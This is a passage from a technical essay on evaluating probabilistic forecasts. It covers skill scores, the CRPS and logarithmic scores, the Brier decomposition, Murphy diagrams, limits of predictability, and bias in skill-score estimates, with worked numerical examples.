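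A penalty for missing forecasts discourages such choices. According to *EnergyBench*, the forecasting platform Predico gives a missing forecast the 75th percentile of that day's scores, which is worse than most of them. *EnergyBench* can safely leave out failed forecasts because it runs every model on its own computers, so the models' developers can't choose which days are scored.

### When large numbers dominate the average

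Even with complete forecasts, a few large cases can dominate an average CRPS or WIS. Suppose the best possible forecast would have an average CRPS of 1 in a small state and 100 in a large one. A forecaster who scores 2 in the small state and 100 in the large one averages 51, while a forecaster who scores 1 and 102 averages 51.5. The first ranks higher, although its CRPS is twice the best possible in the small state and the second's is only 2% above the best possible in the large one.

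The evaluation of COVID-19 death forecasts dealt with this partly by leaving some places out of its averages. It excluded the national total because the scores for it were so large. It also excluded the territories, because forecasting few or no deaths there was easy and models that covered them would have had better averages.

Bolin and Wallin's idea of local scale invariance makes the problem precise. A score is locally scale invariant if shifting a correct forecast by a small fraction of the outcome's standard deviation, σ, raises the expected penalty by an amount that doesn't depend on σ, and the same holds for small proportional errors in the forecast's spread.

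For a normal distribution and a mean that is a tenth of a standard deviation too high, the increases are:

| Score | Increase in expected penalty | If σ is ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | 0.005 | No change |
| CRPS | about 0.0028σ | 10 times as large |
| Squared error of the mean | 0.01σ² | 100 times as large |

Bolin and Wallin require only that small errors count equally at every scale, because a score that didn't depend on scale at all would have to ignore how narrow the forecasts were. Their scaled CRPS, described in the previous section, meets the weaker requirement. They point out that the ordinary CRPS can mislead when researchers test a map-making model by hiding one measuring station at a time and predicting its value from the rest. Isolated stations are the hardest to predict, so they influence the average most, and the model's accuracy where data are plentiful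 has little effect on it.

Another option is to score the logarithm of the quantity, and *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* also calculates the WIS this way. A forecast that is 20% too high then has the same error whether the count is 50 or 50,000. The score stays proper because it is still the WIS, applied to a different quantity. Counts of zero need some adjustment before the logarithm is taken.

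*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* instead uses the relative WIS to compare places, because the WIS itself depends strongly on the number of cases. But averaging these ratios can change which forecast ranks best.

### The Nash–Sutcliffe loss

Hydrologists have the same problem with rivers of different sizes. Many of them calculate the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, the skill score against the mean observed flow, for each river and then average the results. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss*, worked out which forecast this average rewards. They call one minus the efficiency the Nash–Sutcliffe loss:

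Σ(forecast − observed)² / Σ(observed − mean observed)²

The sums run over all the time steps in one river's record. Squared error on its own is consistent for the mean, but here the divisor depends on what happens. The best forecast at each time step is therefore a weighted mean,

E[wy] / E[w], where w = 1 / Σ(observed − mean observed)²

Possible futures in which the flow hardly varies get a large weight, and those with big swings get a small one.

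Suppose, for example, that a river's flows over two days are equally likely to be 10 and 12 (calm) or 20 and 40 (flood). The sum in the divisor is 2 in the calm case and 200 in the flood, so the calm case gets 100 times the weight.

| Forecast | Day 1 | Day 2 | Expected squared error per day | Expected Nash–Sutcliffe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 15 | 26 | 110.5 | 55.8 |
| Weighted mean | 10.1 | 12.3 | about 217 | 2.2 |

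The forecast with the best expected Nash–Sutcliffe loss gives almost no weight to the flood, which has a 50% chance of happening, and its expected squared error is nearly twice the minimum. A model trained to minimise this loss would learn to make such forecasts. In 1973, Murphy worked out which forecasts to report for the best expected individual and collective skill scores, but he left open the case in which an evaluator adds up separate skill scores, each based on several forecasts. Tyralis and Papacharalampous solve that case for squared error.

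The two kinds of mean are the same if, for example, the possible flows are distributed symmetrically around one constant level. The difference also tends to shrink in long records if the spread of the flows becomes predictable, because every possible future then gets nearly the same weight. Ten years of daily flows from a river with a stable climate should therefore be much safer than a few weeks that may or may not include a flood.

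An evaluator can avoid the problem by dividing by a number fixed in advance, such as the variance of each river's flow in earlier records. Large rivers then no longer dominate the average, and the ordinary mean remains the best forecast. Shchur and colleagues apply the same principle within each task when they divide by a series' past seasonal changes.

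## Does the percentage mean anything?

A skill score of 30% means that the forecast achieved 30% of the improvement over the reference that a perfect forecast would, one that is certain about every outcome and always right. The achievable improvement is smaller, and often much smaller, so 30% understates the forecast's share of it.

### The ceiling set by the ideal forecast

The best realistic standard is the ideal forecast, which is the correct probability given the information available at the time. If that probability is q, the ideal forecast's expected Brier score is q(1 − q). Over many cases in which q varies around the long-run frequency π, the average is

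π(1 − π) − variance of q

Climatology's expected score is π(1 − π), so the highest skill score that anyone can expect is

maximum skill = variance of q / (π(1 − π))

Suppose the chance of rain is 10% on half of all days and 30% on the rest. Climatology has an expected Brier score of 0.16 and the ideal forecast 0.15, so the maximum skill is about 6%. If the two chances are 5% and 95%, the scores are 0.25 and 0.0475, and the maximum skill is 81%. A forecaster with 5% skill in the first climate has achieved four-fifths of the possible improvement, while one with 40% skill in the second has achieved about half.

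In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2025) simulated medical predictions that exactly matched each patient's true risk. The maximum skill in the last column follows from those results.

| True risks | Event frequency | Brier score of perfect predictions | Maximum skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 50% | 0.167 | 33% |
| Loosely clustered around 50% | 50% | 0.200 | 20% |
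| Tightly clustered around 50% | 50% | 0.227 | 9% |
| Osteoporosis | 7% | 0.054 | 17% |
| Smoking | 26% | 0.168 | 13% |

For the last two rows, Hoessly fitted statistical models to a US health survey and treated the estimated risks as the true ones. If those risks were right, nobody using the same facts about each person, such as age, education and weight, could expect more than 13% skill at predicting who smokes.

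### Regions, rare events and lead times

Dividing by climatology's score, which is meant to make forecasts for different places comparable, adjusts only for how often the event happens. The highest possible skill also depends on how much the event's chance varies from case to case. In another of Hoessly's simulations, the true risks were spread evenly and the predictions had random errors of up to 20 percentage points. These predictions had a Brier score of 0.179, or 28% skill. Perfect predictions for the loosely clustered risks have only 20% skill, although the event is equally common in both settings.

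The maximum achievable skill is usually low for rare events. Suppose forecasters can always tell whether an event's chance is half its usual level or one and a half times that level. The highest skill they can expect is 25% if the event happens half the time, 6% if it happens 20% of the time and 0.25% if it happens 1% of the time. A forecaster who could correctly rule out the 1% event on nine days out of ten, and correctly give it a 10% chance on the tenth, could still expect only 9% skill.

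The ceiling also changes with lead time. Take a normally distributed quantity that varies around a stable mean, with a correlation of 0.8 between successive days, 0.8² between days two apart, and so on. If forecasters have only the latest value to go on, the ideal forecast is centred on the best mixture of climatology and persistence. Its skill is:

| Days ahead | Squared error, against climatology | CRPS, against climatology | Squared error, against persistence |
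|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 41% | 23% | 18% |
| 4 | 17% | 9% | 30% |
| 7 | 4% | 2% | 40% |

Nobody could improve on any of these forecasts, yet they seem to get worse with lead time when compared with climatology and better when compared with persistence. The first two columns also give different percentages for the same forecasts. This is why Wheatcroft warns against comparing skill scores based on different measures, even though the scores share a scale.

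### A ceiling that nobody knows

Wheatcroft suggests that a more useful quantity would be the share of the attainable improvement:

(S_reference − S_forecast) / (S_reference − S_ideal)

This equals the skill score divided by the maximum skill, but nobody knows S_ideal. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, small errors in the observations grow, so even a flawless model could give only a probability distribution. Wheatcroft objects that the ordinary skill score makes forecasts look as if they could still improve when they may already be as informative as the observations allow.

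The ceiling also depends on what information counts as available. Wheatcroft notes that, in theory, someone who knew the exact state of the world and its laws could predict the result of a football match with certainty. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) divides prediction error into two parts. The irreducible part depends on the outcome and the facts available for predicting it, so it might shrink if more facts were available. The rest also depends on the researchers' methods.

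Suppose that, in the rainy climate where the maximum skill is 6%, a new radar lets forecasters divide the days with a 30% chance of rain into two equal groups, one with a 10% chance and the other with a 50% chance. The maximum skill rises to 19%. A forecaster who keeps making the old ideal forecasts still has 6% skill, but this is now about a third of the maximum.

### Gains in bits

Wheatcroft's other objection to the percentage (apart from its bias in small samples) is that it throws away useful units. With the logarithmic score in bits, the score difference is the average of

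log₂(p/c)

where p and c are the probabilities that the forecast and the reference gave to what happened. An average gain of half a bit means that the forecast's probability was 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as high as the reference's. This is a geometric mean, so it could also describe a forecaster who gave the outcome four times the reference's probability in half the cases and half the reference's probability in the others.

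The same gain can produce very different skill scores:

| Reference's score | Reference's typical probability for the outcome | Forecast's typical probability | Gain | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 50% | 71% | 0.5 bits | 50% |
| 4 bits | 6.25% | 8.8% | 0.5 bits | 12.5% |

A skill score of 25% means that the forecast gave the outcome, on average, 1.19 times the probability the reference gave it if the reference scored 1 bit, and twice the probability if the reference scored 4 bits. Wheatcroft is right that the gain in probability can't be calculated from the skill score alone. But multiplying the skill score by the reference's score gives the gain in bits, so evaluators can avoid the problem by reporting both numbers.

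For other scores, the percentage is sometimes easier to understand. Wheatcroft accepts that if the mean absolute error falls from 4 to 3, a skill score of 25% has a simple meaning, because the forecasts are on average 25% closer to the outcomes. If the mean squared error falls from 4 to 3, the skill score is also 25%, but the root-mean-square error falls only 13%, from 2 to 1.73. The Brier score is also a squared error. The CRPS is closer to the mean absolute error, since it has the same units as the quantity being forecast.

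*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) offers an interpretation of the Brier skill score, though Wheatcroft doubts that the score has a useful one. If users' cost ratios are spread evenly over all possible values, the score is the share of expected value that the forecasts capture, out of all that would be available to someone with perfect foresight.

### Why the logarithmic score of a density has no percentage

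A percentage change makes sense only if zero on the scale has a meaning, which Pohle and colleagues call a meaningful origin. The Brier score and the CRPS have one, because zero is the score of a perfect forecast. If a perfect forecast scored 3, an evaluator could subtract 3 from every score to make zero the perfect score. This doesn't work for the logarithmic score of a density, because there is no perfect score to subtract.

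The logarithmic score's zero depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a forecast of a river's level and climatology both have normal distributions and are well calibrated, with standard deviations of 10 cm for the forecast and 20 cm for climatology. The table shows their expected logarithmic scores in bits and what the skill formula would give if someone used it anyway.

| Unit | Forecast | Climatology | Score difference | "Skill score" |
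|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millimetres | 8.691 | 9.691 | 1 | 10% |
| Centimetres | 5.369 | 6.369 | 1 | 16% |
| Feet | 0.439 | 1.439 | 1 | 69% |
| Metres | −1.275 | −0.275 | 1 | −364% |

A density of 0.04 per centimetre is the same as 4 per metre, so switching from centimetres to metres multiplies every density by 100 and lowers every logarithmic score by 6.64 bits. The difference between the two scores stays at one bit, but their ratio changes, and in metres the better forecast gets a negative skill score. With the CRPS, the same switch divides both scores by 100, so the skill score doesn't change.

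If the river's level were rounded and the forecast gave a probability for each rounded value, a perfect forecast would score zero and the skill score would be defined. The percentage would still depend on the arbitrary choice of rounding. It would be about 16% with rounding to the nearest centimetre and 10% with rounding to the nearest millimetre, although the gain would be about one bit in both cases.

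### Skill as a relative change

Pohle and colleagues find a percentage easier to interpret than an average score or a score difference, which is nearly the opposite of Wheatcroft's view. Mason also calls many scores essentially abstract numbers. His example is a Brier score of 0.1. Measured against climatology, that score is 60% skill for an event that happens half the time and −11% skill for one that happens 10% of the time.

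On this reading, 30% skill is a 30% reduction in the average penalty. It doesn't depend on how much improvement was possible, just as a 30% fall in road deaths is easy to understand even if nobody expects deaths to reach zero. Pohle and colleagues accept that even the ideal forecast would have less than 100% skill, and that its skill is usually unknown. They found that letting the parameters of an economic model change over time reduced the penalty for its probabilistic forecasts by about 6%. This clearly shows the difference between the two versions of the model, but not how much more a third version could reduce the penalty.

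This is a good answer to Wheatcroft's objection about the ceiling, but it makes the percentage less useful for judging whether an improvement is large. In the climate with rain chances of 10% and 30%, no method could achieve the 10% improvement that Pohle and colleagues give as an example of a worthwhile gain. The 1% improvement that they think might not be worth the effort would be a sixth of the largest improvement possible.

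They also go too far in calling score differences uninterpretable. A difference in bits shows how much more probability the forecast gave to what happened. The expected difference in Brier score shows how much closer, in squared distance, the forecasts were to the actual probabilities. Wheatcroft goes too far in concluding there is no persuasive case for the skill form, because few readers could judge a fall in the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.15 without working out the percentage or something like it.

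### Estimating the ceiling

Researchers often estimate the highest achievable skill by running a model many times from slightly different starting points, treating one run as if it were the real world, and scoring the others as a forecast of it. They call the result potential predictability.

Wesselkamp and colleagues tested how many generations ahead the Ricker model could forecast before its skill score fell to zero. The model is a simple ecological equation for a population's size from one generation to the next. Their version let the growth rate and the number of animals the environment can support vary randomly by about 3%. They made 1,000 runs and used the CRPS to compare them with the model's own long-run distribution. From one starting time, the skill score reached zero after nine generations. Over many starting times, it took 16 generations on average, and the middle half of the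 results ranged from about 6 to 21.

These limits apply to a population that behaves exactly like the model. Real populations experience shocks that the equation leaves out, and those shocks would probably shorten the limits. Wesselkamp and colleagues stress that these are not the "true" limits of predictability and that a different model would probably give different ones.

Climate scientists use the correlation between the ensemble's average and one of its members, called potential skill, in a similar way. *A note on the role of the initial error structure* (2024) describes it as the level for forecasting systems to reach, provided that the model represents the real system properly. In its experiments, actual and potential skill stayed close when the members' starting errors lay in the dominant direction of instability. When the errors were random in all directions, actual and potential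 skill differed considerably after 200 days.

A model can also make the world look less predictable than it is. The best-known case is the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pattern of air pressure that influences European winters. *A Bayesian framework for verification and recalibration of ensemble forecasts* (2015) estimated that the standard deviation of its predictable part was 1.73 times that of its unpredictable part in the observations, but only 0.21 times in the model. If these estimates are right, the maximum skill in squared error against climatology is 75%, while the model's ability to predict itself would suggest 4%. *Signal and noise in regime systems* (2019) uses the term "model predictability" instead of "potential predictability" because a model's ability to predict itself isn't a reliable upper bound on skill.

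It is unclear how common this problem is. In *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts*, Roberts and Vitart (2024) found signs of it at some lead times in large-ensemble forecasts from 80 start dates, but not in smaller-ensemble forecasts from 3,120 start dates with the same model.

Bröcker and Bach (2025), in *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules*, extend the comparison to any proper score. They first work out the skill that the forecasts would have if outcomes really followed the forecast probabilities. They compare it with the skill after recalibration, which replaces each forecast with the actual distribution of outcomes that follow it. Mason's overconfident rainfall forecasts, and a cautious set with the numbers reversed, show how different these can be:

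| Brier skill score | Forecasts of 80% and 20%, actual frequencies of 60% and 40% | Forecasts of 60% and 40%, actual frequencies of 80% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| If the forecast probabilities were correct | 36% | 4% |
| Actual | −12% | 20% |
| After recalibration | 4% | 36% |

The cautious forecasts have five times the skill they would have if their own probabilities were correct. Bröcker and Bach applied several versions of their test to seasonal forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, and the results were less clear-cut about whether the model was too cautious.

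The skill after recalibration is the highest skill achievable with the information already in the forecasts, so someone with better data or a better model might exceed it. It is also hard to estimate from a short record, because a recalibration fitted to a few outcomes will score too well on those same outcomes.

Good forecasts can at least show that an earlier estimate of the limit of predictability was too low. *Unraveling the Mystery of Indian Summer Monsoon Prediction* (2018) reports a correlation of up to 0.82 between forecasts and observed monsoon rainfall, and concludes that about 70% of the year-to-year variation is predictable, much more than an earlier estimate. That correlation is the highest among averages of different sets of model runs, so part of it may be luck. It also rose as the model improved, so the next model could raise it again. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*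 (2024) argues that we can never know whether we have reached the practical limit, because we can't know that we have removed all the avoidable error.

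## Does a higher skill score mean a better forecast?

A higher skill score means only that a forecast did better on one scoring rule. Another proper rule can reverse the order of two imperfect forecasts, as in the five-event example in the first section. Two forecasts with equal skill on the same rule can also have very different faults.

### When proper rules disagree

Suppose it rains on 20% of days over the year, but in one dry month the true chance is 5% every day. Throughout that month, one forecaster says 1% and another says 12%. The table shows their expected scores, using natural logarithms, and their skill relative to a constant forecast of 20%.

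| Forecast | Brier score | Brier skill | Logarithmic score | Logarithmic skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.049 | 30% | 0.240 | 18% |
| 5% (ideal) | 0.048 | 32% | 0.199 | 32% |
| 12% | 0.052 | 25% | 0.227 | 22% |

The ideal forecast scores best under both rules, but the rules rank the other two differently. The Brier score favors the 1% forecast because it is 4 percentage points from the true chance, while the 12% forecast is 7 points away. The logarithmic score, which gives larger penalties to probabilities that are too close to zero, favors the 12% forecast. When it rains, the penalty is 4.6 for the 1% forecast and 2.1 for the 12% forecast.

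The same thing happens with whole distributions. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, compares two forecasts of a normally distributed quantity with a standard deviation of 1. Both get the mean right but the spread wrong by the same factor, one too wide and the other too narrow. If the factor is 2, their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The wide forecast has the better expected logarithmic score, 2.5 bits against 3.2, but the narrow one has the better CRPS, 0.61 against 0.66. Du warns that this doesn't mean the logarithmic score favours wide forecasts in general.

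If two forecasts are each ideal given their information, and one uses all the other's information and more, the better-informed forecast can't have a worse expected score under any proper scoring rule. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) illustrates this with five invented forecasters. Three made ideal forecasts from increasing amounts of information. The other two had the same information as the best-informed of the three, but one was too pessimistic and the other too optimistic. The CRPS and the logarithmic score both ranked the three ideal forecasters in the right order, with the best-informed first overall, while an improper score ranked the pessimistic forecaster first.

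### Calibration and discrimination

To see what lies behind an average Brier score, sort the forecasts into groups that share the same probability. In group k, the forecaster said p_k and the event happened with frequency f_k. By the algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper, the average penalty in the group is

(p_k − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k)

Now average over all the forecasts, and let f be the overall frequency of the event. The average of f_k(1 − f_k) is f(1 − f) minus the variance of f_k, so

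Brier score = mean of (p_k − f_k)² − mean of (f_k − f)² + f(1 − f)
= calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is also the Brier score of sample climatology. Dividing by it and subtracting from 1 gives

Brier skill score = (discrimination − calibration error) / uncertainty

Meteorologists usually call the first two terms reliability and resolution, which can be confusing because a large "reliability" term is bad.

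Forecasters can therefore reach the same skill score in different ways. In the example below, the event happens half the time, and each forecaster uses two probabilities equally often.

| | Calibrated forecaster | Cautious forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 30% and 70% | 42% and 58% |
| Actual frequencies | 30% and 70% | 20% and 80% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.048 |
| Discrimination | 0.04 | 0.09 |
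| Brier skill score | 16% | 17% |
| Skill after recalibration | 16% | 36% |

The cautious forecaster is much better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but loses most of the advantage by staying too close to 50%. Someone with a long record of these forecasts could more than double their skill by replacing 42% with 20% and 58% with 80%. Nobody can improve the calibrated forecaster's numbers in this way, because they already match the frequencies. The skill scores of 16% and 17% do not show this difference.

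Murphy's original derivation of the split, in 1973, was long. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, found a much shorter one. Let B be the average score, p the forecasts as issued, q the same forecasts after recalibration and r the reference. Then

B(p) = [B(p) − B(q)] − [B(r) − B(q)] + B(r)

This holds because the extra terms cancel. The first bracket is the calibration error, the penalty that recalibration would remove. The second is the discrimination, the improvement of the recalibrated forecasts over the reference. The cautious forecaster scores 0.208 before recalibration and 0.16 after it, and the reference scores 0.25, so the brackets are 0.048 and 0.09, as in the table.

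Nothing in this equation requires the Brier score or climatology. Siegert applied it to the CRPS of ensemble forecasts of average European summer temperature, made one to three months ahead for 27 summers. After removal of a constant warm bias, the forecasts scored 0.138 degrees, and further recalibration lowered this only to 0.136. Climatology scored 0.215, but a simple forecast based on the previous summer scored 0.179, because summers were getting warmer. Discrimination was therefore 0.079 degrees against climatology and 0.043 against the simple forecast, and the skill score was 36% or 23%. Almost half of the apparent discrimination was also available from last summer's temperature. (Siegert fitted the recalibration to the same 27 summers, so the true calibration error is uncertain.)

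Bröcker (2009), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that expected scores split in this way for every strictly proper rule. In place of the squared difference, each rule has its own measure of distance: the extra penalty that a forecaster expects from reporting p when outcomes follow q. For the logarithmic score and a yes-or-no event, it is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

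This distance is never negative, so under any proper rule, poor calibration raises the expected penalty and discrimination lowers it. Bröcker also shows that one forecast has at least as much discrimination as another under every proper rule if someone who had only the first could imitate the second by adding random noise to it. But the better-informed forecast can still score worse if its calibration is poor enough. If neither forecast contains all the information in the other, their ranking may depend on the rule.

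Estimating the two terms is harder when nearly every forecast probability is different. With only one forecast per group, each f_k is 0 or 1, and recalibration would appear to turn even random numbers into perfect forecasts. Evaluators therefore put similar probabilities into the same bin, but then the three terms of the decomposition may not add up to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, studied 4,928 forecasts of whether places in the tropical Pacific would be warmer than usual. The Brier score was 0.19, compared with 0.25 for climatology. With a single bin, calibration error and discrimination were both zero, so the three terms added up to 0.25 instead of 0.19.

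The missing part comes from differences among the forecasts within a bin. Stephenson and colleagues add it to discrimination, whereas Siegert's score differences include it in the calibration error. The skill score is the same either way, but how it divides into discrimination and calibration error depends on the bins and on this choice.

### Which forecast is better for which user?

A fruit grower can protect a crop from frost at a cost, or leave it unprotected and risk a larger loss. Let θ be the cost as a share of the loss. If the probability of frost is p, protection costs θ and doing nothing costs p on average, so the grower should protect the crop when p is above θ. Compared with someone who knew whether frost was coming, the grower loses

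θ if p > θ and there is no frost
1 − θ if p ≤ θ and there is frost
0 otherwise

This is the cost-loss model. In *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) call the penalty an elementary score, and there is one such score for each value of θ. When θ equals the event's long-run frequency, the elementary score is the one Taggart and Loveday found to be both proper and equitable.

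If the calibrated and cautious forecasters from the previous example were predicting frost, growers who took the probabilities at face value would have these average losses:

| Cost as a share of the loss | Calibrated forecaster | Cautious forecaster | Cautious forecaster, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
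| 60% | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A grower with a cost of 50% should use the cautious forecaster, who gives the right advice more often. For a grower with a cost of 40%, the cautious forecaster's forecasts are useless. Both of them, 42% and 58%, are above 40%, so the grower protects the crop every night, as if the forecast were always 50%. After recalibration, the cautious forecaster is at least as good as the calibrated one for every grower.

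A Murphy diagram plots the average elementary score against θ, which shows the results for all users at once. If forecast A's curve is never above forecast B's, no user in the cost-loss model would do better with B. A is also at least as good as B on every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events, because each of these rules is a weighted average of the elementary scores. With real data, the evaluator only needs to compare the curves at the probabilities the forecasters used and just below them.

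Proper rules disagree because they weight the values of θ differently. The Brier score gives every value the same weight, and the area under the curve is half the Brier score. The logarithmic score has a weight of 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is about 34 at a cost of 3%, 14 at 8% and only 4 at 50%. In the dry month, a forecast of 1% leads people with costs between 1% and 5% to skip precautions against rain that they should take. A forecast of 12% leads people with costs between 5% and 12% to take precautions they don't need. The second range is wider, so the 12% forecast does worse when all costs count equally. The 1% forecast does worse under the logarithmic score, which gives much more weight to the low costs at which that forecast fails.

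Crossing curves seem to be common. Ehm and colleagues drew Murphy diagrams for ten artificial forecasters, designed to resemble members of the public predicting 21 world events. Only 3 of the 45 pairs had one forecaster that was at least as good as the other for every user. One forecaster had the lowest loss over a wide range of costs, but four others each did best at other costs.

They also compared two sets of real forecasts of whether the US economy was shrinking in the current quarter. At every value of θ, professional forecasters had a lower average loss over 186 quarters than a statistical model based on interest rates, though the difference was statistically clear only at low values. The professionals had the advantage of being able to see economic news from the quarter itself.

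Elementary scores also exist for means and quantiles. For a mean, the user decides whether to invest a fixed amount θ in return for an unknown future payment. Ehm and colleagues used this version to compare the professional forecasters' inflation predictions with those from a survey of consumers. The professionals did better at low values of θ and the consumers at high ones, perhaps because the consumers' forecasts were closer during the high inflation before 1992. The confidence bands for the difference in scores included zero at every value of θ, so neither group was clearly better for any user. For probabilities of three or more outcomes, no equally simple set of elementary scores seems possible.

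### Should a near miss count?

When there are more than two possible outcomes, a scoring rule can also depend on how the forecaster divided the probability among the outcomes that did not happen. A local score depends only on the probability or density given to what happened. For continuous quantities, the logarithmic score is effectively the only proper local score, as Bröcker and Smith explain. The CRPS is not local, because it depends on the whole forecast distribution.

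Football shows what is at stake. A home side that leads by one goal is one goal away from a draw and two from defeat, so Constantinou and Fenton argued in 2012 that a draw is closer to a home win than an away win is, and that scores should reflect this. They recommended the ranked probability score, which adds up squared errors in the cumulative probabilities. Here are two forecasts from one of their examples, with the scores they receive if the home side wins:

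| Forecast | Home win | Draw | Away win | Ranked probability score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57% | 33% | 10% | 0.195 | 0.81 bits |
| B | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.200 | 0.74 bits |

Forecast A has the better ranked probability score, although it gave the actual result a lower probability. Constantinou and Fenton thought A deserved the better score, partly because it would have been more useful to someone betting against an away win.

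In *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, Wheatcroft (2019) replies that one result can't show which forecast was better. If B gave the true chances, it was the better forecast however the match ended. In his simulations, the logarithmic score needed fewer matches than the Brier score or the ranked probability score to identify perfect forecasts. That is a good reason to use the logarithmic score when one of the candidates may be perfect, but the finding doesn't help in choosing between two imperfect forecasts.

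Forecasts with two peaks seem to provide the strongest evidence against the CRPS. Smith, Suckling and colleagues (2015), in *Towards improving the framework for probabilistic forecast evaluation*, imagine a forecast of strong wind from either the east or the west. Suppose the peaks are at 10 m/s in each direction, each with a standard deviation of 2 m/s. If the wind is 10 m/s from the west, the CRPS is 5.2 m/s. If the air is calm, which the forecast had practically ruled out, the CRPS is 4.4 m/s, the best (lowest) score this forecast can get. The logarithmic score is much better for the west wind (3.3 bits) than for calm air (20.4 bits).

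This is less serious than it looks, because an evaluator compares different forecasts of the same outcome, and a forecast of calm air with the same standard deviation of 2 m/s would have had a CRPS of 0.5 m/s, far better than 4.4. But Smith and colleagues have a second version that is harder to dismiss. In it, the air is always calm, and all the available forecasts have the same two peaks, 20 m/s apart, but different centres. The forecast with the best CRPS has its peaks on either side of zero and assigns almost no probability to calm air. A forecast with one peak at zero and the other at 20 m/s scores worse.

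Du points out that this contradicts the common claim that the CRPS rewards forecasters for putting probability close to the outcome. The CRPS measures the error in the cumulative probabilities. The forecast with peaks on either side is wrong by about 10 m/s every time, while the other puts half its probability close to the outcome and the rest 20 m/s away, so their average distances from the outcome are similar. Whether the CRPS ranking is a bad one depends on how the forecast will be used. A sailor who wants to know whether there will be any wind would be much better off with the forecast that has a peak at zero.

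Du also objects that a non-linear change of units can reverse the CRPS's ranking of two forecasts. Wind power, for example, depends on the cube of wind speed. In one of Du's examples, when the speed was between about 11.5 and 11.9, one forecast had the better CRPS for speed and the other had the better CRPS for power, although the conversion didn't change the information in either forecast. Such a conversion doesn't change differences in the logarithmic score, which is an advantage for someone who wants to measure information alone. But an error of 1 m/s matters more for power when the wind is strong, so a user who cares about the distance between forecast and outcome should expect the ranking to depend on the quantity scored, and should score the one that matters to them.

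Another argument Du gives for the logarithmic score is that it has a direct meaning in betting. Suppose a bookmaker sets fair odds from one forecast, and a gambler divides all their money among the outcomes according to another. If the gambler's forecast scores better by an average of one bit, their money doubles with each bet in the long run.

The case for the CRPS is easiest to see when comparing two poor forecasts. Suppose one forecast was 18 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.4, the other was 8 degrees with a standard deviation of 4, and the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees.

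| Forecast | Error of the mean | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 ± 0.4 degrees | 2 degrees | 1.8 degrees | 18.0 bits |
| 8 ± 4 degrees | 12 degrees | 9.7 degrees | 9.8 bits |

The forecast of 18 degrees is more useful for choosing what to wear, but the logarithmic score penalizes it because its distribution is narrow and slightly off. Waghmare and Ziegel list sensitivity to distance as an advantage of the CRPS, and say that the logarithmic score heavily penalizes a forecast whose density at the outcome is too low, even if the forecast was close overall. The CRPS can also be computed directly from an ensemble, whereas the logarithmic score needs a density, which requires smoothing the ensemble first.

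If a forecaster gives zero probability to an outcome that then occurs, the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty, which outweighs any number of good forecasts. The economist Reinhard Selten objected to this severity. Smith and colleagues answer that it can be desirable. One of them works in insurance, where extreme model failures have been a major cause of financial distress, and they suggest that forecasters avoid probabilities of zero. Although Bröcker and Smith see locality as desirable, they accept that an evaluator who has to score forecasts containing such zeros needs a different rule.

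Severe penalties don't guarantee good forecasts of extremes. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a proof that, under weak conditions on the scoring rule, for any true distribution, another distribution has a different tail but almost the same expected score. A forecaster could therefore be badly wrong about the rarest floods and still have nearly the best expected score. Rules that give extra weight to high values can emphasize floods in general, but they can't remove this limit.

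*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) finds no clear criterion for preferring one proper rule to all others, and later authors have drawn different practical conclusions. Du wants every evaluation to include the logarithmic score. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) recommends using several rules, because propriety guarantees nothing about how a rule ranks nearly ideal forecasts. The economist Andrew Patton argues that whoever requests the forecasts should name one exact scoring function in advance.

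Patton's advice is best when there is a single user with known costs, since it also tells forecasters which errors to avoid. A national weather service has too many users for that. Ehm and colleagues recommend Murphy diagrams instead, so that a farmer with cheap frost protection and one with expensive protection can each see which forecast is better for them.

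## How certain is a reported skill score?

A skill score computed from a sample is an estimate, and chance can change it a lot, as the five-event example in the first section showed. Dividing one average by another also biases it.

### Bias from the ratio

Wheatcroft shows the bias with two equally good forecasters. Each one's forecast is the outcome plus a random error, and the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The true skill of either forecaster against the other is therefore zero. Over N cases, the ratio of their mean squared errors follows an F distribution, which has a mean of N/(N − 2) instead of 1. The expected skill score is

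1 − N/(N − 2) = −2/(N − 2)

The expected skill score is about −11% for 20 cases and −2% for 100. It stays the same if the forecast and the reference are swapped, so each forecaster can expect a negative skill score relative to the other.

The bias comes from the same asymmetric scale that distorts averages of error ratios. A forecaster with half the other's error gets a skill score of 50%, while one with double the error gets −100%. This makes losses look bigger than wins, even though each forecaster still beats the other in half of all samples.

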